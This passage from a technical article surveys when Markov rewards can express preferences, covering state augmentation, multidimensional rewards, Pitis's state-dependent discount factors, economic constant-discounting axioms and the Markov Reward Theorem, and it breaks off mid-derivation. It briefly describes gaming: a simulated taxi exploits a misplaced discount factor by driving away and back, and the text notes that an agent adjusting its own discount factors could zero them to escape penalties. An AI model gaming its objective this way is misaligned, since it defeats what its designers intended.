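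We can't infer from these shares how often a real designer would have this problem, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random. The policies they accept usually have something in common, such as getting the parcel to the door. But that common feature may be a pattern that a Markov reward can't capture, such as going round a grid in either direction.

Another experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm has designed. Abel and colleagues used the textbook grid and made the agent slip sideways 35% of the time. They counted two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, these policies choose a safe sideways direction and rely on a slip to make progress. The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and repeated the run 50 times. With the designed reward, the agent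 quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on behaviour that was slightly different on average. This difference is expected, because the designed reward contained much more information about what Alice wanted. Still, the experiment shows that such a reward can be easy to learn from, which the existence theorem doesn't guarantee.

More recent work lets the designer change the reward during learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a proof in which the learner starts by choosing at random among all actions. The designer penalises the worst action and rewards the rest, waits until the learner stops choosing it, then penalises the next worst as well. This can guide a learner towards good behaviour step by step, but it doesn't help Alice with her delivery schedule, because whichever Markov reward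 she ends with, DR and RD still can't both score higher than DD and RR.

### Giving the robot a memory

Alice's reward has no record of what the robot did in the morning. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states. For the delivery robot, state augmentation splits the afternoon into two states, "afternoon after delivering" and "afternoon after recharging". Alice can then give a reward of 1 for recharging in the first and for delivering in the second, and 0 for everything else. Doing the two tasks in either order earns the maximum of 4.74, while DD and RR earn nothing.

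The idea is older than this dispute. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper from the 1990s, gives an algorithm that turns a decision process with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent MDP. *Reward Machines* (2020) uses a machine that moves between a finite number of internal states as events occur, and its current state determines which reward applies. In one example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching an office, but the episode ends with no reward if it breaks a decoration on the way. Such a machine can record whether the robot has delivered today, but it can't keep an unlimited count of how often the robot has visited a place, so it can't express rewards that depend on that count.

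*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) extends the method to rewards that depend on how well a sequence of events satisfies a specification. A monitor tracks the events, and its state is added to the agent's state. The paper proves that, with this addition, a Markov policy can be optimal for the original, history-dependent goal. Any policy that uses the monitor's state corresponds to one that computes that state from the history, and both receive the same sequence of rewards.

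This repair fits a suggestion that Abel, Dabney and colleagues make in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*. When their algorithm finds no reward, the designer can take this as a sign that the state leaves out something the task needs. In their original paper they did not simply let rewards depend on history, because an agent may be unable to learn from such rewards. One extra bit for the morning adds little to the state, unlike the million records that the pothole survey needs.

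Even with a running total of past rewards added to the state, some goals can't be reduced to an ordinary reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), building on a result by Bowling and colleagues, finds that this is true of goals about the whole distribution of returns that aren't expected utilities.

Bowling and colleagues trace the problem with the delivery schedule to their new axiom, which says that adding the same step to the front of two futures may weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. Alice's preference does reverse, since she wants the robot to recharge after a morning of deliveries but to deliver after a morning of recharging. Once the afternoon's state includes what happened in the morning, these are preferences about different futures and no longer conflict.

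### More than one number

Alice could also keep the two states and use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each action a list of rewards and sets a minimum return for each reward. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum, so the agent doesn't have to maximise anything.

Miura's solution to the two-state counterexample also works well for the delivery robot. Each delivery gives a reward of +1 for service and −1 for wear, and recharging gives 0 for both. The robot's return must be at least 2 for service and at least −8 for wear.

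| Policy | Service | Wear | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 10 | −10 | No, too much wear |
| DR | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| RD | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| RR | 0 | 0 | No, too little service |

Miura proves that this approach works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy has exactly the same visit counts as an acceptable one. The proof treats each policy's counts as a point in space. Each reward, with its minimum, cuts the space along a flat boundary and keeps the points on one side. A cut can remove an unacceptable point and keep every acceptable one if the unacceptable point isn't a weighted average of acceptable points. Deterministic policies are the corners of the space of possible counts, and a corner is never an average of other points, so a cut can always remove an unacceptable one. In the worst case, the designer needs a separate reward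 for every unacceptable policy.

A single reward with a single minimum can separate acceptable points from unacceptable ones exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable points is also a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. The delivery schedule fails this test because the point halfway between DR and RD is also halfway between DD and RR.

The proof doesn't cover policies that use chance, and for these the method can fail. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin every morning and every afternoon to decide whether to deliver. Its returns are 5 for service and −5 for wear, so it meets both minimums, although on half of all days it does the same thing twice. Adding more rewards wouldn't help, because its visit counts are exactly halfway between those of DR and RD. The problem doesn't arise if the robot remembers the morning and gets the reward described above, because tossing coins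 then earns only half the maximum.

Bowling and colleagues agree that lists of rewards can express more goals than a single reward, but they point out that the extra goals violate at least one of their axioms. Miura suggests that sets of acceptable policies can violate independence, whereas Bowling and colleagues say that the delivery schedule violates their axiom about time. The two diagnoses rest on different descriptions of the options. If only average visit counts matter, an even mixture of DR and RD and an even mixture of DD and RR are the same option, yet independence requires the first to be better. If whole histories matter, the mixtures are different options. Alice could then score each history by its discounted number of days with one delivery and one recharge, and rank lotteries by their average score. Her preferences would satisfy all four expected utility axioms and violate only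 the axiom about time.

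## Is it justified to discount the future at a fixed rate?

State augmentation repaired the delivery schedule by giving the robot a record of its morning, but it leaves the MDP's fixed discount factor unchanged. That factor shrinks value by the same proportion at every step, whatever the agent does. In 2019 Pitis asked whether rational preferences have to take this form. He started from seven axioms, including the four expected utility axioms, and derived a reward and a discount factor. This discount factor can vary with the state and action, and can even exceed 1.

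### Three paths along a cliff

An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever, always in the same direction, on one of three parallel paths (high, middle or low). At each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it can never climb up. Pitis assigns utilities to seven courses of action, and the last column gives the returns in an MDP with a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

| Course of action | Utility | Return at γ = 0.9 |
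|---|---|---|
| Stay low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, stay one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, stay one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 0 | −20 |

The utilities look rational. The low path is the best place to be, reaching it sooner is better than reaching it later, and an agent that never gets there is better off on the high path than in the middle.

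The returns come from rewards chosen to fit the best behaviour. From the high path, jumping twice immediately is worth 70, and staying one step first is worth 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. The reward for staying one step in the middle must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An agent that stays high forever therefore gets a return of −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30, and one that stays in the middle gets −20. Both returns are wrong, and they rank the two paths in the wrong order.

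A different discount factor would not help. The two rewards are 60 − 70γ and 70 − 80γ, so the reward in the middle is always higher by 10(1 − γ). Over an endless walk, this makes the return higher by exactly 10, whatever γ is.

A step of delay has different effects on the two paths. From the high path, immediately jumping twice is worth 20 more than staying there forever. If the agent first spends a step on the high path, the difference halves to 10. On the middle path, the corresponding difference falls from 80 to 70, a factor of 0.875. A fixed discount factor would therefore have to equal both 0.5 and 0.875. Changing the scale of the utilities can't remove this conflict, because positive affine transformations preserve ratios of differences.

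### Ranking prospects

To decide whether such utilities are rational, Pitis needed axioms about preferences, so he had to choose what those preferences would rank. Abel and colleagues let Alice rank policies or trajectories, but Pitis found problems with both.

A trajectory doesn't show what might have happened. Suppose the delivery robot takes the bumpy alley and the parcel survives. Someone who ranks trajectories has to decide whether to judge the result or the risk, but judging the risk requires knowing what the robot would have done with a broken parcel, which isn't in the trajectory. Ranking policies has a different problem, because a policy doesn't specify where the agent is. If no road connects two towns, one policy may be better in the first town and another in the second.

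Pitis therefore ranks prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is the uncertain future of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy Π, which may depend on history.

He also assumes Markov preference, which means that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or on what happened before the agent reached s. The delivery schedule seems to violate this assumption, because the better plan for the afternoon depends on the morning. Pitis solves this by grouping all histories that end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of later plans, and treating each group as its own state. For the delivery robot, this splits the afternoon into two states, as state augmentation did. Any preferences can satisfy the assumption after this grouping, but there may be infinitely many groups even when the original environment has only a few states.

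Another difficulty is that the expected utility theorem requires a ranking of all prospects and of lotteries over them, but an agent only ever chooses between prospects that start in its current state. A robot at the depot, for example, can't choose to be at the customer's door instead. Pitis borrows the veil of ignorance, which John Harsanyi and John Rawls used in arguments about justice. He imagines a chooser outside the environment who picks between lotteries over prospects, including prospects that start in different states. He adds that a designer is in a similar position, because the designer can set the agent's internal memory to anything and may not know exactly which memory corresponds to which history.

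### Three axioms about planning

The expected utility axioms now apply to lotteries over prospects. Pitis adds three more.

Under the axiom of the irrelevance of unrealisable actions, an agent in state s is indifferent between two policies that produce the same process from s. This excludes Alice's wish about a cellar the robot never enters. The axiom's modest role in the proof is to make "take action a now and follow Π afterwards", written aΠ, a single option, regardless of what the first-step rule would have prescribed in other states.

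Dynamic consistency connects preferences before and after an action. If T(s, a) is the lottery over next states, the axiom is

(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω),

where ≻ means "is strictly better than". Suppose the robot is about to enter the alley and prefers planning to ring the bell over planning to leave the parcel on the step. Once it has committed itself to the alley, it must still prefer ringing the bell. The axiom compares plans only up to the moment before the robot learns the result of its action. If it then finds that the parcel is broken, leaving it on the step may be better.

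*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a weaker condition for preferences that depend on a record of the past. If one plan is at least as good as another after every possible outcome, it must also be at least as good beforehand. Pitis's axioms imply a condition of this kind, because independence extends the ranking from separate outcomes to a lottery over them, and dynamic consistency applies that ranking to the time before the action.

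Horizon continuity requires that if an agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows. This excludes some intelligible preferences. Suppose a customer cares whether the robot ever drives into a pond, but not when. Driving in after n steps then has the same low utility for every n, so its utility never approaches that of staying dry.

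These axioms are already enough to prove a standard result about MDPs, that if an optimal policy exists, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step. Suppose Π is optimal, and the agent uses Π's first rule for one step and then starts Π from the beginning. Wherever the first step leads, restarting Π is at least as good as continuing with the rest of it, because Π is optimal from every state. By dynamic consistency, the new policy is also at least as good as Π when compared before the first step. Repeating the argument shows that using the first rule n times before starting Π is at least as good as Π, and horizon continuity extends this to using the first rule forever.

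### Deriving the reward and the discount factor

Pitis's main theorem follows from comparing two ways to score a plan Π, given a state s and an action a. Before the agent takes the action, the score is U(s, aΠ). After the agent acts, but before the result is known, the score is the expected value E[U(s′, Π)], where s′ is the next state.

By dynamic consistency, the two scores put all plans in the same order. That alone would allow the first score to be any increasing function of the second, such as its square root. But plans can include coin tosses, so both scores also represent the same preferences over lotteries. Utilities that do this can differ only by a positive affine transformation. There must therefore be a number R(s, a) and a positive number Γ(s, a) such that, for every plan Π,

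U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

This is the Bellman equation, the usual recursion for the value of a policy in an MDP, with Γ(s, a) in place of the fixed γ. The reward is the intercept of the line that relates the two scores, and the discount factor is its slope.

On the cliff, two points determine the line for staying on the high path. A step there turns a future worth 70 into one worth 60, and a future worth 50 into one worth 50. The slope is 10/20 = 0.5 and the intercept is 60 − 0.5 × 70 = 25. The line then gives utilities for courses of action that weren't in the original list. Staying high for two steps before jumping twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55, and staying for three is worth 52.5. The utilities approach 50, as horizon continuity requires. The full set of numbers in Pitis's supplement is:

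| Step | Reward R | Discount factor Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |

The original seven utilities determine only the rows for staying high and staying in the middle. The low path, for example, has only one possible future, so any pair with R + 100Γ = 100 fits.

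Over a longer course of events, the discount factors multiply, so the utility is R₀ + Γ₀R₁ + Γ₀Γ₁R₂ + … If the discount factor is fixed and the task never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every return equally and changes no preference. But if the factors vary, this favours courses of action with high factors, because they give more weight to the extra rewards that follow.

The coin tosses are important to the proof. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people who care when uncertainty is resolved. Pitis compares his prospects to the options in their theory, which also leave uncertainty unresolved, and bases his dynamic consistency axiom partly on theirs. But his recursion is more restrictive than their theory. For example, it excludes a person whose score before an action is the square root of the score after it.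 Suppose two plans score 100 and 0 after the action. If a coin is tossed after the action to choose between them, the score before the action is √50, or about 7.1. If the coin is tossed before the action, the score is the average of √100 and 0, which is 5. This person ranks the two plans consistently but prefers the later toss.

Pitis's proof excludes such preferences because it treats the two tosses as the same option. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended their theory to strategies in decision problems with a finite number of steps, so a concern for timing doesn't by itself rule out sequential planning. Someone may want an early answer to make other arrangements, but a good model would include those arrangements among the later actions. The straight line in Pitis's theorem is therefore a reasonable requirement in many cases, but it does not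 follow from dynamic consistency alone.

Pitis also proves that every MDP with a fixed discount factor below 1 satisfies all seven axioms. The converse is false, because the utilities in the cliff example satisfy the axioms but no fixed discount factor fits them. The axioms therefore don't justify the standard model.

### Discount factors above 1

Dynamic consistency requires only that Γ be positive. Horizon continuity also requires Γ to be below 1 for any step the agent can repeat with certainty. Repeating such a step n times multiplies the difference in value between two later plans by Γⁿ, and this difference must shrink to zero as n grows. If the agent can't be sure of repeating a step, Γ may be 1 or greater for that step.

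Pitis gives an example in which an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle. He keeps the reward of 25 but raises the discount factor to 1.2. After a trip, the agent jumps straight to the low path, which is worth 80 from the middle. The utility X of this prospect satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80),

so X = 182.5. If the agent never tripped, its total would grow without limit. After twenty steps it would already have about 4,670 from the high path, but the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million. The chance of staying up halves at each step while the weight on future rewards grows by only 20%, so the expected utility is finite.

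Pitis proves a general version for environments with finitely many states, under a mild technical condition. If we multiply each row of a policy's matrix of transition probabilities by the discount factor for the action taken in that state, the powers of the resulting matrix must converge to zero. The discount factor can therefore be large at one step if chance or small factors at other steps make up for it.

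Some factors above 1 reflect only how the chooser behind the veil compared different starting points. Suppose a robot shuttles between a depot and a street, with a factor of 1.5 on the way out and 0.5 on the way back. Multiplying the utility of every prospect that starts in the street by 1.75 doesn't change any of the robot's choices, but it changes the factors to about 0.86 and 0.875. Rescaling can't remove the 1.2 on the cliff, because that step can lead back to the state it started from.

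Economists had already found the same recursion and concluded that the factor can't exceed 1. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, studied preferences over endless streams of consumption. He showed that consuming c and then receiving the stream y has utility v(c) + B(c)U(y), where B(c) corresponds to Γ. If B(c) were above 1, putting n periods of consumption c in front of two streams with different utilities would multiply the difference between their utilities by B(c)ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases. This is impossible because Epstein assumes that utility is continuous and that consumption has a maximum, which together make utility bounded. A similar argument excludes B(c) = 1. R. F. Meyer had used the same kind of argument in 1976.

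Pitis doesn't accept this argument for agents because it assumes that every sequence of steps has a utility, including sequences that can never happen. His example is a chess program, which can't play e4 again and again, so it makes no sense to ask how good that would be. The assumption suits Epstein's subject, because people can consume the same amount every year. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Pitis's own axioms produce the same bound for any step that an agent can repeat with certainty.

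### A fixed rate that fits only the best policy

A designer could still keep a fixed discount factor and choose rewards that make the right policy optimal. Pitis shows that this is always possible when the preferences have an optimal policy. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, let

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)],

where U*(s′) is the utility of behaving optimally from s′, and U*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. The proof works like the earlier one for replacing one discount factor with another: these rewards make the optimal values in the MDP equal the optimal utilities, so the same policy is best. Pitis calls this the optimizing MDP. For a given γ, it is the only one in which the optimal value of every action matches its utility.

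This method produced the rewards of −3 and −2 on the cliff. Ng and Russell's theorem gave a set of rewards under which a known policy is optimal. Pitis gets a single reward because he starts with complete preferences, but that reward still correctly represents only the optimal part of those preferences.

For an environment with finitely many states, he also calculates the error for other policies. Let u be the list of a policy's true utilities from each state, v its returns in the optimizing MDP, and v* the optimal returns. Let T be the policy's table of transition probabilities and Γ a table with its discount factors on the diagonal. Then

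u = v − (I − ΓT)⁻¹(Γ − γI)T(v* − v).

The last bracket is the policy's regret, or how far its returns fall short of the best possible. If the regret is zero, value and utility agree. Otherwise, the error depends on how far the true discount factors are from the fixed one, and the inverse adds up the consequences over all later steps.

On the cliff, staying high forever returns −30 and the best return is 70, so its regret is 100. With a true factor of 0.5, the formula gives −30 − (1/0.5) × (0.5 − 0.9) × 100 = 50. Staying in the middle returns −20 and the best return from there is 80, so its regret is also 100. With a true factor of 0.875, the formula gives −20 − (1/0.125) × (0.875 − 0.9) × 100 = 0. The same regret thus corresponds to a true loss of 20 on the high path and 80 in the middle.

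If every true factor were below γ, the fixed-rate model would never overestimate a policy. Pitis notes that nobody can guarantee this, since some factors may exceed 1. Even a model that always underestimates policies can rank them in the wrong order, as it does here.

Agreement about the optimum is therefore little reassurance about an agent that is still learning. Suppose training changes an agent's behaviour from staying high forever to jumping to the middle and staying there. In the fixed-rate model, its return rises from −30 to −20, which looks like progress. With the variable factors from Pitis's supplement, its utility falls from 50 to −2. If the agent went on to find the low path, it would reach the optimum, but if it stopped there, it would be worse off than before. Pitis's formula does imply that, in a given finite environment, regret close to zero means a true loss close to zero.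 But it gives no assurance about agents that remain far from the optimum, as agents with general-purpose objectives may always do.

### The assumption behind a constant rate

The economic theories that yield a constant rate rest on an assumption that Pitis leaves out. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied consumption programmes, which are infinite sequences of what someone consumes in each period. He assumed continuity, some sensitivity to what is consumed, stationarity, no complementarity between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst programme. From these assumptions he derived impatience, a preference for having good things earlier, for at least some classes of programmes.

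Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version of the argument for a constant discount factor. Two axioms are central:

- Stationarity: putting the same first item in front of two programmes doesn't change which is better.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: a preference between two pairs of items for the first two periods doesn't depend on what comes later.

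Pitis points out that stationarity resembles dynamic consistency, but his axioms include nothing like initial-tradeoff independence. Epstein proves that his own first four assumptions lead to the variable factor B(c). If he also assumes initial-tradeoff independence, meaning that preferences between lotteries over the first two periods don't depend on consumption in later periods, the factor must be the same for all c. Epstein notes that requiring this independence for the first period alone would not be enough.

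The extra assumption excludes discount factors that vary between activities. Suppose one activity has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and another has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.9. If the future is worth 0, the first activity is better, by 10 to 0. If the future is worth 50, the second is better, by 45 to 35. The first is like a treat that makes a person care less about what comes next, so it is a bad idea when something important is coming. Preferences like these are not obviously irrational. Epstein himself called a variable rate of time preference an appealing generalisation, and he used it in a model of economic growth in which people become more impatient as they consume more.

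A fixed discount factor therefore needs a separate justification for treating all steps of delay alike. The interest rate justifies this for the factory that replaces ageing machines, but Pitis's axioms don't justify it for an agent with a general-purpose objective.

Economists also had trouble with options that never arise. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that Koopmans applied his axioms to every conceivable programme, which inadvertently ruled out unbounded utility. They solve this by restricting the set of programmes and requiring that a sufficiently remote future have little effect on preferences. The requirement is close to horizon continuity, and the restriction resembles Pitis's refusal to rank impossible games of chess.

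Stationarity has been called the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model, because people violate it. Suppose someone values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its size, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, this person takes the 10, because the 15 is worth 7.5. Offered 10 in ten days or 15 in eleven, the same person chooses the 15, which is worth 1.25 against 0.91. Ten days later, when the 10 is available immediately, the person will want to switch to it.

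Variable factors in Pitis's sense don't produce such reversals. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) clarifies the difference by separating two properties. Under multiplicativity, the discount for a long delay is the product of the discounts for its parts. Under time homogeneity, the discount depends only on the length of the delay. Under mild technical conditions, the two properties together imply a fixed rate. Hyperbolic discounting keeps time homogeneity but loses multiplicativity, because two separate one-day delays give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while a single two-day delay gives 1/3. Pitis's factors, by contrast, always multiply along a course of events, but the same number of steps can lead to different discounts.

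Pitis acknowledges that a well-known review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue found little empirical support for the standard discounting model. He replies that people regularly act irrationally, so their behaviour doesn't refute a theory of how an agent should choose. That defence is weaker when the reward is meant to express what people want. Whether rationality requires dynamic consistency is also disputed.

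### Using variable discount factors

Reinforcement learning researchers had begun to vary the discount factor for practical reasons before Pitis gave axioms for doing so. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) separates the environment from the task, so that one environment can be used for many tasks. Its discount factor γ(s, a, s′) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current state, the action and the next state. A factor of 0 ends an episode because later rewards no longer count, and the agent can then move back to the start. The same model therefore covers tasks with and without an end.

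She tested the idea with a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Every step except a successful pickup or drop-off gives a reward of −1. Turning adds a further penalty, which doubles with a passenger on board. With a discount factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi minimised turns on the way to the passenger but then had to make turns with the higher penalty, for a total reward of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached the passenger from a better direction and got −7.7.

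A third version set the discount factor to 0 in the state where the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board. The taxi collected the passenger and then kept driving away and back, because each return cut off the negative rewards from the rest of the journey. A badly placed discount factor can thus produce behaviour as perverse as that produced by a badly chosen reward.

Pitis presents his theorem as a justification for a slight generalisation of White's model that allows discount factors above 1. But White's factor can also depend on the state an action leads to, whereas Γ(s, a) depends only on the current state and the action. Suppose an action leads by chance to either of two states, with factors of 0.9 and 0.1. Before acting, White's agent gives plans for the first state nine times as much weight, relative to plans for the second, as the probabilities alone would justify.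 Once it has acted, but before it sees the result, only the probabilities matter. Its ranking of plans can therefore change, which violates dynamic consistency. The problem doesn't arise if the result of every action is certain.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) goes further and treats the discount factor as a variable in the environment, with its own equation for how it changes. This covers state-dependent discount factors, which are common in economics, and a form of hyperbolic discounting. Such a model can describe a person whose plans conflict over time, but it doesn't make that person's preferences dynamically consistent.

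Other recent work is about learning and planning with these objectives. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* presents a method that doesn't rely on the usual recursion, and reports better results than standard methods in all three of its non-exponential cases. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discounting with sensitivity to risk, and *AdaGamma* (2026) uses state-dependent discounting to let agents adapt to different time scales. Letting an agent adjust its own discount factors is dangerous if they are supposed to express the objective. An agent that adjusted them to raise its return could set them close to 0 whenever it expected penalties, and would then have no reason to avoid them.

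Pitis's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making* (2025), restates his conclusion as a recommendation that general-purpose reward structures "should allow for functional time preference". The designer then has to choose a discount factor as well as a reward for every state and action, and a small error in the factor can cause a much larger error in value. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100 at a factor of 0.990 and about 111 at 0.991. The factors also depend on the length of a step. If a robot starts making decisions twice as often, a factor of 0.81 per step has to become 0.9 to keep the same discounting over time.

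In his 2019 paper, Pitis suggests two ways to make this easier. A designer could specify the total discounted weight that each state receives over the long run, since these totals don't depend on how finely one divides time. Or, instead of using a single MDP, the designer could let the agent choose a goal first and then use a separate MDP to pursue it. People may find goals easier to compare than detailed courses of action. Pitis also concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people for their preferences between prospects, which his theorem starts from.

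## Exactly which preferences can a step-by-step reward express?

Most people can rank courses of events, though few could rank prospects. A customer can choose, for example, between a parcel that arrives today through the alley and one that arrives tomorrow through the park. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) started from such rankings and worked out when a per-step reward can reproduce them. Bowling and colleagues did the same a year later for agents that see only part of their environment. Both results are "if and only if" conditions, so they also identify the preferences that no Markov reward can express.

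### Memoryless preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rank lotteries over trajectories. A trajectory is a finite chain of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the resulting state, which is where the next transition starts. The four expected utility axioms don't relate the utilities of different trajectories, so a customer could like the robot ringing the bell after a trip through the park but hate it after one through the alley.

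The memorylessness axiom excludes such preferences. For any trajectory τ that ends in a state s, and any lotteries L and M over what happens from s onwards,

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M,

where τ·L means τ followed by L. The past may affect how good things are overall, but it can't change which future is better.

Preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four if and only if every transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

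u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

with a utility of 0 for the empty trajectory. The proof works like Pitis's derivation of his generalised Bellman relation, with memorylessness in place of dynamic consistency. The reward r(t) and the multiplier m(t) are the intercept and slope of the line that relates u(L) to u(t·L). A designer now needs two numbers for each transition instead of one for each trajectory.

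The multiplier acts as a discount factor, but it can be larger than 1. It allows two better options to be worth less together than two worse ones, which is impossible when rewards are simply added. Suppose a robot can spend the morning on a scenic route, with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, or on a direct route, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. In the afternoon it can do a big job worth 10 or a small one worth 8. The scenic route is better on its own, and the big job is better after either route. Yet the scenic route and the big job are worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 together, while the direct route and the small job are worth 1 + 8 = 9.

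Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain the plain sum from a stronger axiom, additivity. Take two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, lotteries L and M over what follows, any other lotteries N and K, and any probability p. Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

holds exactly when the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

N and K measure how strong a preference is by offsetting it. The big job is better than the small one by 2 after the direct route, but only by 1 after the scenic route. Suppose a fair coin decides between the robot's day and another outcome, and that other outcome is better by 1.5 if the small job is chosen. The big job is then still the better choice after the direct route, but not after the scenic one. Additivity forbids this reversal because it doesn't let the past change even the strength of a preference.

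The proof that every multiplier must then be 1 is short. Let τ be a future with a utility other than 0, and ε the empty trajectory. An even chance of τ or ε is as good as an even chance of ε or τ. By additivity, we can put the same transition t in front of τ on the left and in front of ε on the right:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ.

In utilities, this says that r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1. (If nothing that can follow t has any value, the multiplier makes no difference and we can set it to 1.)

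This sum has no discount factor, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a chance of ending the task can replace one. If the task has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the robot has an 81% chance of reaching its third step, so that step's reward gets the same weight as it would with a discount factor of 0.9.

Some preferences depend only on where a trajectory ends, as in chess but not in figure skating. For these preferences, the utility of a trajectory is φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ, so one number per state is enough to specify it.

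### Four assumptions about Sutton's sentence

Bowling and colleagues wanted a result about the reward hypothesis itself, so they had to say what each phrase in Sutton's sentence means. They make four assumptions:

- "Goals and purposes" are preferences over lotteries of finite histories.
- In a given environment, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its lottery over histories is always at least as good.
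- The "cumulative sum" is made from a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, for each pair t of an observation and an action. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factors of all earlier steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected sum is at least as high from some number of steps onwards.
- "Well thought of" means that, for any such preferences, some r and γ rank the policies in the same way as the preferences do.

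The assumption about comparing policies replaces Pitis's horizon continuity and allows preferences that his axiom excludes, such as those of the customer who cares whether the robot ever drives into a pond, but not when. We can express this preference by giving the step into the pond a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0, and every other step a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. Any policy that eventually drives into the pond then has a total reward of −1, however long it waits, and a policy that never does has a total of 0.

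The drawback is that some policies can't be compared. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on without discounting, and another earns 0.5 once and then nothing. The first total alternates between 1 and 0 while the second stays at 0.5, so neither policy stays ahead. This can happen even if the person has a definite preference between any two lotteries over finite histories.

### From strength of preference to an axiom

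A Markov reward needs some rule for how a step affects the value of what follows. Bowling and colleagues built theirs from the idea that lotteries can show how strong a preference is. Suppose we want to say that A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D. With utilities, this is

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

If we move the negative terms to the other sides and divide by 1 + α, the weights on each side add up to 1. Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, so we can make the same statement without mentioning utilities:

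1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

Now let t be a step that comes before A or B. We want to say that the step multiplies the difference between A and B by γ(t). So we compare t·A and t·B with A and B, and use γ(t) for α:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

This is the temporal γ-indifference axiom, and it must hold for every step t and all lotteries A and B over histories.

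For example, suppose a customer values a book at 10 and socks at 4. An hour's wait has a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.5, so the book after an hour is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and the socks after an hour are worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of the delayed book and a 1/3 chance of immediate socks is worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of delayed socks and a 1/3 chance of the immediate book is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4, so the customer is indifferent between the two.

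If γ(t) = 1, both weights are a half. A coin toss decides whether the customer gets the book or the socks, and the customer doesn't mind which would come with the hour's wait. If γ(t) = 0, the axiom makes t·A and t·B equally good, so nothing after t matters.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four expected utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a utility function u, with u(ε) = 0 for the empty history ε, such that

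u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, and lotteries rank by their expected utility.

To get from the axioms to the formula, start with the utility function that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides, and shift it so that the empty history has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Then apply the new axiom with h for A and ε for B. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

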